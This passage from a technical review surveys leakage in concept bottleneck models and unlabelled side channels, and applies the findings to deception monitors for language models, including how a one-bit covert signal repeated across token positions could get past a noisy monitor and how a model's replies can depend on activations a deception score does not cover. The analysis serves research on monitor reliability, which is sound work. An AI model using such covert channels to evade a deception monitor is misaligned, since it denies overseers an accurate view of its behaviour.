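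The calculation assumes Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every dimension and independent between dimensions. It also assumes a limit on the signal's power, without which the capacity would be infinite. The 28.7 bits are an upper bound under these assumptions, not a measurement of any model. Reaching that bound would take an ideal code, and training may produce a much worse one or none.

Real activations may also violate the assumptions in ways that raise the capacity limit. A network usually computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, so the "noise" is mostly variation caused by topic, grammar and other content. Later layers may be able to predict some of that variation and subtract it. If the noise is correlated between dimensions, some directions have less noise than others, and a signal in those directions can carry more information. Without noise, the only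 limit is numerical precision, which is 64,000 bits for 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each.

### Why low capacity may not protect a short message

A defender could add noise until the capacity fell below a chosen limit. The noise would need almost 2,900 times the power of the signal to bring the ceiling in this example down to one bit per token position, and even that might not be enough.

Moskowitz and Kang show why with a channel that slows down with each use. The first bit takes one unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. After n bits, the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows, so the channel has zero capacity. Yet it delivers the first four bits perfectly in 15 units of time. A channel that transmits 100 bits in the first unit of time and pure noise afterward also has zero capacity.

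They therefore propose a small message criterion to supplement capacity. It specifies how many bits the defender is worried about, how long they would take to leak, and how accurately they would have to arrive to do harm. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes between systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only if information escapes at a high enough rate.

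A small, fixed leak can defeat a deception monitor because the message is only one bit and the model has the whole reply to send it. Even an uncertain reading of that bit can influence the answer. Suppose a defender adds enough noise to cut the capacity of the 4,000 dimensions to a tenth of a bit per token position. A reader of one position would still guess the bit correctly about 65% of the time. If the model repeats the signal at every position and the noise varies independently between them, a reader that combines 100 positions would be wrong in only about one in 10,000 replies. Longer replies would therefore need a stricter limit per token.

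## Experiments on information stored in the wrong concept

Researchers have used concept bottlenecks on small image tasks, where they know the true value of every concept, to see what information training puts into a channel. The early experiments found leakage in the supervised channel, meaning that the score for one concept also contained information about other concepts or the final answer.

### Predicting parity from digits that never appear

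Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a bottleneck to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left every 4 and 5 out of the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true labels for both concepts were therefore always "no", so predicting parity from those labels alone would be 50% accurate.

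The researchers used sequential training, in which they first trained the concept part, then fixed it and trained a second network to predict parity from the two concept scores. The second network still reached 69% accuracy, even though parity played no role in training the concept part.

The scores carry extra information because they are graded. A concept classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the image lies from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from "no" to "yes". Suppose two images score 0.001 and 0.02 for "is a 4". Both scores mean "no", but the second image lies closer to the boundary, perhaps because it shows a 9, which shares some strokes with a 4. A later network can use that difference. Each score is a rough coordinate for the image, and several together narrow down its position.

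In the digit experiment, the main direction of variation among the images had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score. That direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy.

The concepts do not even need to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. They then predicted whether images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 showed an odd or even number, using either the concepts' 0-or-1 values or a network's graded scores for them.

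| Random concepts | Accuracy from 0-or-1 values | Accuracy from graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that saw all the pixels reached 99%. A hundred graded scores therefore carried most of the information the task needed, although none of the concepts had a meaning. The 0-or-1 values also carried a good deal of it, but accuracy with them levelled off at about 78%.

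Design choices affect the amount of leakage. In an artificial task with two input features and three concepts, predictions from the true concept labels were 74.5% accurate, compared with 95.9% from the graded scores and 99.3% from the features themselves. Using a sigmoid function to limit the scores to between 0 and 1 reduced the 95.9% to 89.5%. A concept score's accuracy in predicting an outcome is therefore poor evidence that the concept itself predicts it. For example, a model's "increased tremors" score could predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors did not.

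### When a concept is missing

An incomplete concept set is the more relevant case for monitoring a language model. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task from three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the answer was "yes" if at least two numbers were positive. The network's only inputs were seven nonlinear functions of the numbers.

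With true labels for only two of the concepts, accuracy cannot exceed 75% and AUROC cannot exceed 0.875. When the two labels agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends entirely on the third concept. A network trained on the two true labels reached both limits exactly.

A bottleneck with scores for the same two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999. It was trained jointly, with one loss that rewarded both correct concepts and correct answers, so errors in the answer could change the concept scores. The scores still predicted their own concepts well, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also predicted the third concept, which is statistically independent of the other two.

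| Bottleneck | AUROC of the first two scores for their own concepts | AUROC of the same scores for the third concept |
|---|---|---|
| All three concepts labelled | Above 0.999 | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| Two concepts labelled | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| Two labelled, plus one unlabelled dimension | Above 0.999 | 0.68 and 0.69 |

The unlabelled dimension in the last row was a small unsupervised channel meant to encode the missing concept separately. It reduced leakage into the labelled scores almost to the level of the model with all three labels, but it did not reliably encode the missing concept. Over repeated training runs, it predicted that concept with an AUROC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and in some runs it carried information about the two labelled concepts.

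The average AUROC of 0.4 may understate how much information the unlabelled dimension held. No label fixes the dimension's direction, so its value may fall when the concept is present, and an AUROC near 0 is then as informative as one near 1. Such reversals could explain some of the wide spread. Even so, a developer could not have predicted from the design which information the dimension would hold, and the labelled scores leaked in all three models.

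Removing the correlations between dimensions did not stop the leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method that aligns each labelled concept with its own dimension and decorrelates all the dimensions. The network's task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left "is a 3" unlabelled. The trained network passed the method's purity tests, but a newly trained probe that read any single dimension could identify any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no".

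This happened for two reasons. Signals with zero correlation can still share information, as the two-bit example showed. The purity tests also reduced each dimension, which was a small grid of numbers, to a single value before checking it. The result comes from one training run, which the researchers chose because it passed the tests, while most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well. The output layer's weights in that run would have misled anyone who read them as an explanation, because "is a 1" had a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" had a weight of 0.056, although the two matter equally to the task.

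### Joint, sequential and independent training

Earlier in 2021, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues had traced leakage to joint training, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They returned to the task of grading arthritis from knee x-rays and trained bottlenecks each on only one of the ten clinical concepts. For comparison, they predicted the grade from that concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the grade, with the first column averaged over the ten concepts.

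| Training method | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

In independent training, the prediction part learns from the true concept values, and developers connect it to the concept part only afterwards. With joint training, a single concept score predicted the grade almost as well as all ten. For one concept, the error in predicting the grade was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the jointly trained score, so that score must have contained much more information about the grade than its label did.

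Margeloiu and colleagues considered sequential training about as good as using the true values, but its average error is slightly lower (0.64 against 0.69). This fits the parity experiment, in which a sequentially trained model clearly leaked information. Although the prediction part cannot change the scores, it can learn to use any information in their gradations.

Independent training removes that opportunity because the prediction part is never trained on the concept part's scores. The concept part is the same network as in sequential training, so its scores contain the same extra information, but the model has not learned to use it. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that makes a bottleneck work as intended.

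A concept's score does not necessarily respond to the right part of the image. In both jointly and independently trained models for classifying birds, the "wing pattern" score seemed to depend on the whole bird, although Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that this result is partly due to the tools used to trace the dependence.

### Defining and scoring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage by the information that the score gains. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the correct answer to the task (not the network's output, as in the bypass inequality). The two kinds are:

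- Concept-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for two different concepts i and j

In the three-number task, knowing the true value of one concept raises the chance of guessing the answer correctly from 1/2 to 3/4, which corresponds to about 0.19 bits of information. A score that fully determined the answer would provide one bit, so its concept-task leakage would be 0.81 bits. The concepts are independent, so I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) is zero and any score that predicts another concept has inter-concept leakage.

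Parisini and colleagues turn each definition into a score between 0 and 1. The concept-task leakage score, CTL, takes the difference between the two sides, divides it by the entropy of Y, replaces negative values with zero and averages over the concepts. The inter-concept score, ICL, does something similar for pairs of concepts, but it uses the information shared by the two learned scores, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ), instead of the definition's I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ). ICL can therefore rise because two learned scores both vary with something irrelevant, such as image brightness, even if neither reveals the other's label.

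CTL can miss leakage in two ways. A score that predicts its own concept badly loses information about the answer, and this loss can cancel out the leaked information. CTL also measures one concept at a time, so it would be zero if two scores revealed the answer only in combination, as A and B do in the two-bit example.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by taking all the concepts together:

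leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the true labels are known, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains when the scores are also known. The researchers estimate the difference as in conditional probing, by training one classifier on the true labels and another on both the labels and the scores.

This measure also misses some leakage, so the two approaches complement each other. If the true labels already determine the answer, H(Y | C) is zero and so is the measured leakage, whatever the scores contain. In the three-number task, the measure could reach half a bit for the model with two labelled concepts but would be zero for the model with all three, even though that model's scores also leaked.

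Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimate on artificial data with a leak they had inserted. The estimate fell as they reduced the leak in nearly all of their settings, but its quality depended on the classifier, and gradient-boosted decision trees worked best. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often gave negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information. In a preliminary test on jointly trained bottlenecks, also with artificial data, measured leakage fell as training gave more weight to the concept labels.

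Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same definition of leakage but use decision trees to find which examples it affects, which an average over the whole data set does not show. They first build a tree that sorts the examples using only the true 0-or-1 concepts. When the tree cannot divide a group any further, they try to split it using the graded scores of the concepts already used for that group. If a score separates the answers, the extra information must come from its grading, and the improvement gives the leakage for that group.

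### How well the scores predict behaviour

A practical test of leakage is to replace the model's concept scores with the true labels. If the prediction part relies on information hidden in the scores, this removes that information, and accuracy may fall. Parisini and colleagues measure this loss by giving the true labels to both the model's prediction part and one trained on those labels, then taking the difference in accuracy.

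The problem can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with ten times as much weight on the concept labels as the other. Both predicted every concept and every answer almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with true labels, the model with the higher weight lost no accuracy, while the one with the lower weight lost 67 percentage points. The lower-weight model also had higher CTL and ICL.

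Over many models and eight data sets, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight. ICL's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 and was significant on three. The Oracle Impurity Score was also clearly positive for models with no leakage.

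CTL predicted the loss less well on photographs than on most of the artificial data, with correlations of 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions. These correlations mean that CTL accounts for about half of the variation in loss between models for birds and a quarter for skin lesions. CTL is useful for choosing between designs, but it cannot guarantee that a particular model will respond correctly to a correction.

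The benchmark is also imperfect. Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy after corrections as proof of leakage, but leakage can also occur without a fall. For example, concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector of numbers. Developers often make random corrections while training these models, so the finished models respond well to corrections even when the vectors contain a lot of information about the answer. In these models, giving the concept labels more weight made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy almost unchanged.

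With these scores, Parisini and colleagues identified several conditions that increase leakage:

- **Little weight on the concept labels.** More weight reduced leakage, but never to zero in models with graded scores. Too much weight made some models fail at the task or leak more again.
- **An incomplete concept set.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **Too simple a prediction part.** When the answer was a nonlinear function of the concepts and the prediction part was linear, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.
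- **Too rich a format for the concepts.** Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities between 0 and 1, even though the labels were only "yes" or "no".

The third condition resembles Debot and Marra's example of a linear output layer that cannot compute XOR from two concepts. If the later layers cannot do part of the computation, training can move that part into the concept scores.

### The shuffled-label test

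*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, includes a test that does not require estimating mutual information. The test shuffles the concept labels between training images, so a picture of a cat may receive the labels of a truck. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but no longer describe the image. A model that relies only on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

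The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where chance is 1%.

| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Latent-class bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Hard bottleneck (0-or-1 concepts) | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3% |

The label-free model had reached 64.8% with the true labels, so shuffling them made no real difference. Its labels come from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase, and its output layer reads graded activations. The concept list for this data set has 892 entries, and that many graded activations can preserve most of the useful information about an image even if their names are meaningless, as with the random concepts in the digit experiment.

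To run this extreme test, the researchers had to switch off a filter in the label-free model that would normally have rejected every shuffled concept. The test still shows that the output layer does not depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. In a second check that supports this, the researchers replaced all the concepts with their true values. The hard bottleneck's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1%, while the label-free model's fell sharply.

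In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined several models that learn their concepts from systems like CLIP. They found a model's task accuracy was not strongly related to the quality of its concepts. Their leakage measure extends the idea behind the parity experiment. They rank concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, start with the least correlated, and check whether the model's scores for those concepts predict the answer better than the true labels do.

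### Hard and soft concepts

The shuffled-label results favour hard concepts, which pass only a 0 or a 1 to the prediction part, over soft ones, which pass a graded score. Rounding would also have prevented the leak in the first parity experiment, provided the concept part correctly classified both concepts as absent in every image, because the prediction part would then have received the same two zeros each time.

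This result need not conflict with the 78% accuracy that Mahinpei and colleagues obtained from 100 random hard concepts, because the labels in that experiment described the image. Each label recorded which side of a boundary the image fell on. Parisini and colleagues would not call this leakage, because the labels contain the same information. Shuffled labels contain no information about the image, so the shuffled-label test shows whether a model can pass on such information without help from its labels, but not how much leaks when the labels are correct. The test also left out the standard soft bottleneck, the design in which the early experiments found leakage.

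Hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, can leak information through errors. A list of 112 such concepts can hold 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 bird species takes fewer than eight, so a few systematic errors could reveal the species. Joint training can reward these errors because they improve the final answer, whereas independent training has no loss term that rewards them.

Published comparisons do not always separate these two factors. Parisini and colleagues tested hard models trained independently and soft models trained jointly, so the gap between them reflects both. The random-concept experiment isolates the effect of grading, because it used sequential training for the soft scores, while the x-ray experiment isolates the effect of the training method.

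How much accuracy a model loses by using hard concepts depends on the concept set. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports small losses with full sets: hard concepts reached 67.3% accuracy against 67.5% for soft concepts on birds, and 38.0% against 39.3% on CIFAR-100. With incomplete sets, a hard bottleneck loses accuracy, while a soft one can maintain it through leakage. Debole and colleagues note that leakage may not always be worth avoiding, since in some settings it has made models respond better to corrections.

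### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments measured leakage inside a language model, but a counterexample from a toy task is enough to refute the general claim that an almost perfectly accurate concept score contains no information about other things. A deception monitor's accuracy alone therefore cannot show that its score reflects only deception.

The mechanism also applies to linear probes. A linear probe's score before the final σ function, w · h + b, is proportional to the signed distance between the activation vector and the probe's boundary. Two honest replies may score −5 and −2 because they differ in topic or style, so a change in the score doesn't necessarily mean a change in honesty.

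The consequences of leakage depend on how the monitor connects to the model. In a bottleneck, leaked information can reach the output through the concept scores. If information leaks into the score of an attached probe, it can mislead people who interpret the score, but it gives the model no new route to the output. A language model with labelled concepts built into its computation is more like a bottleneck.

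The sizes of these effects do not carry over to language models. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the strong performance of random hard concepts partly to the simplicity of handwritten digits, which vary in relatively few ways. Their toy model also had only one unlabelled dimension, whereas a language model has thousands. Those extra dimensions might hold information that would otherwise leak into the labelled concepts, but a test with one unlabelled dimension cannot show whether they do.

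The measures would also need changes. CTL, ICL and the conditional measure all require true labels for the concepts, and two of them require a single correct answer. For most text, nobody has labelled every relevant concept, and many continuations are acceptable. Estimates of mutual information become biased when the variables have many dimensions. For this reason, Parisini and colleagues compared concept embedding models only with one another and did not compare the models' vectors with the true labels.

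The shuffled-label test avoids these estimates, but its results would be hard to interpret for a model that also has an unsupervised channel. Such a model could use that channel to stay accurate with meaningless concept labels, even if nothing leaked into the labelled concepts. Measuring how much the model relies on the unsupervised channel requires a different kind of test, such as the Sidechannel Independence Score.

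## Experiments on how much predictions depend on unlabelled channels

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) measures how often a model gives the same answer when its unsupervised channel no longer depends on the input. It tests whether the model uses the channel, whereas the leakage scores test what information a channel contains.

### Switching off the unsupervised channel

Debot and Marra, who devised the score, first write every bottleneck with an unsupervised channel in one form. From an input x, the model produces concepts c and unlabelled activations u, and an output part turns both into a probability for each answer y:

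p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(u | x) · p(y | c, u)

The sum runs over all possible values of c and u, but many designs compute a single c and a single u for each input, which leaves only one term. The model's default mode uses p(u | x). Bottleneck mode replaces this with p(u), which is the same for every input. The output part still receives values for u, but only the concepts can make its answers differ between inputs. SIS is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer.

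An SIS of 100% means that switching off the channel never changed the answer. The lowest plausible score depends on the task. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of inputs in default mode and always answers "yes" in bottleneck mode, its SIS is 80%, even though the concepts have no effect on its answers in bottleneck mode.

The score also depends on the choice of p(u). The simplest choice is the distribution of the channel's values over the training set. For models whose channel is a long vector, Debot and Marra use the average vector instead, to save computing time. The output part may never have received a vector like that in training, so some changed answers may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information.

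A score measured on a test set is an estimate, and Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to say how precise it is. For n independent test inputs, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). They give the example of a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. Setting the bound equal to 0.05 gives:

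ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The interval is therefore about 55.7% to 64.3%. The bound requires about 4,600 inputs to guarantee a margin of two points. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower interval, but its margin is still three points at n = 1,000.

### Results on faces and digits

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two image tasks. CelebA contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as blond hair and beards. The models had to predict three attributes ("male", "young" and "attractive") that the remaining concepts do not fully determine. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. The concepts are which digit each image shows, so they fully determine the sum.

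The researchers rounded every concept score to 0 or 1 and stopped errors in the answer from changing the concept scores during training. This largely prevented extra information from passing through graded scores, leaving the unsupervised channel as the main way for the models to get it.

Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both tasks. On MNIST-Addition, this included models whose output part was a neural network. These models could have computed the sum from the concepts alone, but nothing in training discouraged them from using the unsupervised channel.

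Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the two modes' output probabilities. With the penalty, the models that have a neural output part reached high accuracy on MNIST-Addition and barely relied on the channel. On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, the penalty let the developer choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher SIS.

The penalty could reduce accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, the most accurate model with a linear output layer scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. For the attribute "young", many of the largest weights belonged to unlabelled neurons in the unpenalized model, but to concepts such as grey hair in the penalized one. Penalized models also responded more to corrected concepts. Two existing methods for encouraging concept use, one of which switches off the unlabelled channel at random during training, raised SIS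 less than the penalty did.

Part of the improvement in SIS may come from how the researchers measured it. In bottleneck mode, they used an average over the training data as the replacement value for unpenalized models, but penalized models used a value learned during training. The learned value should cause fewer spurious disagreements because the output part was trained to handle it.

### Missing computation and missing information

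The tradeoff on MNIST-Addition was worse for models with a linear output layer, which were either very accurate and completely dependent on the unsupervised channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Although the digits determine the sum, a linear layer cannot compute it from them.

In Debot and Marra's XOR task, the channel can include two unlabelled neurons, one that is 1 when only the first concept is present and another that is 1 when only the second is. The linear layer can then compute XOR by adding them. Suppose the four combinations of concepts are equally likely and the layer relies on these neurons alone. In bottleneck mode, each neuron is fixed at its average of 1/4, so the model gives the same answer to every input and its SIS is 50%.

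Yet the neurons hold no information that is missing from the concepts, so if the concept scores are correct, the unsupervised channel adds zero bits to them and the bypass inequality rules out a bypass. A low SIS shows that a model relies on unlabelled activations, but not that information about a monitored concept bypasses its supervised channel.

Replacing the output layer can remove this kind of reliance. One of the five designs applies learned logic rules to the concepts. It could in principle compute the sums, but it failed to learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra gave it rules extracted from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of the channel.

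An earlier measure, the completeness score, asks how much of the useful information is in the concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Here Y is the correct answer, C is the set of true concept labels, and X is the input. The denominator equals I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C), so the score is 1 exactly when I(Y; X | C) = 0. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of a complete concept set only requires I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. In the task where the answer depends on the signs of three numbers, the two labelled concepts provide half a bit about the answer and the input provides the other half, so completeness is 0.5.

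Havasi and colleagues estimate completeness by training a small network to predict u from c, then comparing how well the model predicts the answer with the predicted u and with the real u. In the XOR task, the small network could reconstruct both neurons from the concepts, so completeness would be 1 while SIS was 50%. Debot and Marra point out that completeness can also be 1 when the output layer ignores the concepts, as long as the channel contains only information that the concepts also contain.

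### What a strict bottleneck costs

Missing information and missing computation both reduce the accuracy of a strict bottleneck. Havasi and colleagues identified a third cause, which is that most bottlenecks predict each concept separately and so cannot represent the fact that some combinations, such as fur and scales, do not occur together. On birds with a complete concept set, a hard bottleneck of this kind identified 79.5% of species correctly, compared with 82.7% for the best soft one. Predicting the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones, raised the hard bottleneck to 81.7%, which closed much of the gap without any unsupervised channel. It also raised the share of images with every concept correct from 68.0% to 81.4%.

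The loss in performance also varies with the task. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) converted ordinary text classifiers into strict bottlenecks, using concepts proposed by a small language model. The bottlenecks built from BERT, an early language model, used between 10 and 16 concepts. Two versions scored 90.6% and 91.1% on sorting news stories by topic, against 91.0% for the original classifier. On medical abstracts they scored 57.5% and 59.2%, against 62.7%.

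To decide when they had enough concepts, Bhan and colleagues temporarily added an unlabelled connection and measured its share of each decision:

share = |w · h| / (|w · h| + Σ |aᵢ| · |ĉᵢ|)

Here w · h is the connection's total contribution to a class, and aᵢ is the weight on concept score ĉᵢ. They added concepts until the connection's average share stopped falling, and then removed the connection. The formula tends to understate reliance on the unlabelled connection, because positive and negative contributions inside w · h can cancel before the absolute value is taken, while the concepts' contributions cannot. The connection can also decide the prediction when its share is small, if the classes' scores are close.

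A strict bottleneck may reduce a model's performance more when it generates text than when it sorts text into a few classes. When Madsen and colleagues removed the part of the representation that neither labelled nor discovered concepts explained, their language model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

### The case for benign leakage

Given these costs, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control extra information instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Let R be the unsupervised channel, Ĉᵢ the model's score for concept i, and Ĉ₋ᵢ its scores for all the other concepts. For a bottleneck with a separate unsupervised channel, the conditions are:

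- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the unsupervised channel, R, supplies all the information about the answer that the concept labels lack. Localization means that concept i's own score contains what the concept contributes to predicting the answer. If R held a copy of a concept that mattered to the answer, the concept's score would add no information about the answer beyond what R already supplied, so the left side of the localization condition would be too small.

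To encourage both, he adds a loss to training. For each example, the training procedure sets all the concept scores to their true values, leaves the unlabelled activations alone and penalizes errors in the resulting answer. If the output part can represent the true probabilities, the lowest loss it can reach is:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so the only way to lower this minimum is to raise I(Y; R | C), the left side of the sufficiency condition. There is no similar proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that if the true concepts are available in known positions, using them there is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

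His main test used the bird task with only 22 labelled concepts. The bottleneck had 22 labelled units and 500 unlabelled ones, and he compared it with a strict bottleneck whose output part was trained on the true concept labels.

| Measure | 500 unlabelled units, with the added loss | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The larger model was far more accurate than the strict bottleneck, and its concept scores were almost as good. It was also more accurate on average across different numbers of corrected concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected.

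He then compared the five largest output weights for each bird species. On average, the model with the added loss shared 4.31 of the five with the strict bottleneck. Two strict bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the added loss, the larger model shared only 2.01 with the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the usual measures, the model with the added loss is as interpretable as the strict one. He also points out that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete concept set cannot fully explain the right answer either.

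These results show that concept corrections can still be useful when a model has an unsupervised channel. Havasi and colleagues had already found this in models trained on only some of the concepts. On hospital records, corrections worked exactly as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On birds, they worked almost as well unless the model had only one or two groups of concepts. The output part of these models had learned from true concept labels, which has much the same effect as the added loss.

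Without such training, predictions can depend mostly on the unlabelled channel. On the same incomplete bird task, Marcou and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model with 500 unlabelled variables and no added loss barely changed as they corrected more concepts. With the loss, corrections helped the 500-variable model about as much as they helped a model with 20 unlabelled variables. All these models predicted the concepts about equally well, so the quality of those predictions did not show which models were not using their concepts.

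The weight comparison is weaker evidence because it considers only five of the 522 weights for each species. If those five were each 1.0 and the 500 unlabelled weights were each 0.1, the unlabelled weights would add up to ten times as much without affecting the overlap. The unlabelled activations also have no fixed scale, so a unit with large values can have a strong effect through a small weight. The model's extra 25.7 points of accuracy must come from information beyond the 22 labels. Some of that information may be in the graded concept scores, but the 500 unlabelled units are the obvious source.

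### When correcting a concept makes the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses an example based on XOR to prove that the two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help.

Let C be a labelled concept and U an unlabelled fact, both independent fair bits, and let the correct answer be C + 10U. The model's concept score Ĉ is wrong 1% of the time. The unsupervised channel stores Z = Ĉ XOR U, from which the output part recovers U by comparing Z with Ĉ. Suppose that C is 1 and U is 0, so the correct answer is 1, but the score is wrongly 0:

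- Before the correction, Z is 0 and matches the score. The model infers that U is 0 and answers 0, an error of 1.
- After someone corrects the score to 1, Z is still 0 and no longer matches. The model infers that U is 1 and answers 11, an error of 10.

Correcting the concept raises the average squared error over all inputs from 0.01 to 1. Localization holds exactly in this example, and the channel falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits. Raising the multiplier above 10 could make the increase in error arbitrarily large.

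The example shows that the conditions are not a guarantee, but it doesn't count against the training method, because the added loss would heavily penalize this arrangement. Verghese and colleagues therefore tested the method on bird images, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and 32 unlabelled units. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and tracked the average loss on the test images.

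Without the added loss term, correcting all 50 concepts made predictions worse, raising the prediction loss by 0.0198 on average. With the term, correcting all 50 lowered the prediction loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders in which the concepts were corrected, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. A second penalty, for any single correction that increases the prediction loss, reduced this share to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

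In calculating the 91.2%, the researchers counted any rise above a hundred-millionth. The worst rise along the way averaged 0.0054 with the first loss alone and 0.0004 with both, so most of the harm was slight. These are averages over all the test images, however, so the errors on a few images could still be large.

### Whether the defence applies to monitoring

Espinosa Zarlenga defends models whose concept scores people correct, and the evidence for that use is fairly strong. He calls worries about shortcuts and changes in the data legitimate but does not try to answer them. A deception monitor is used differently, because nobody supplies the true value of "deceptive" while the model runs. Whoever relies on the monitor has only the model's own score and needs to know what happens when that score is wrong.

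The added loss does not cover that case, because it trains the output part with every concept score set to its true value, so a second copy of a concept in the unsupervised channel has no benefit. But training also includes the ordinary loss on the answer, which uses the model's own scores. When a score is wrong, a correct copy in the unsupervised channel can improve the answer, so this loss can reward carrying the concept there. None of these experiments probed the unlabelled units for the labelled concepts, so they do not show whether training produces such copies.

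Localization should rule out such copies, but meeting the condition only approximately offers little protection when the concept is rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. Knowing whether a reply is deceptive then removes at most 0.0015 bits of uncertainty on average, so the right side of the localization condition cannot exceed 0.0015 bits. If the monitor's score were always "honest" and the unsupervised channel held a perfect copy of the truth, the left side would be zero. The two sides would differ by at most 0.0015 bits, and most estimates of mutual information are too coarse to detect a difference that small.

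A model's average response to corrected concepts has the same weakness as a measure. The model could respond well on every ordinary input and still rely on the unsupervised channel in the few conversations that matter most. Debot and Marra note that a model can respond strongly to its concepts while the unsupervised channel still carries a lot of task information. A good response to corrections therefore shows that the model uses the supervised channel, but it doesn't rule out use of the unsupervised one.

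High concept accuracy does not rule out dependence on unlabelled channels. In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison, concept AUC differed by a quarter of a point between a model with no unsupervised channel and one that gained 25.7 points of accuracy from information beyond its labels. Similarly, a deception score could perform well on a benchmark while the model's replies depend heavily on activations that the score does not cover.

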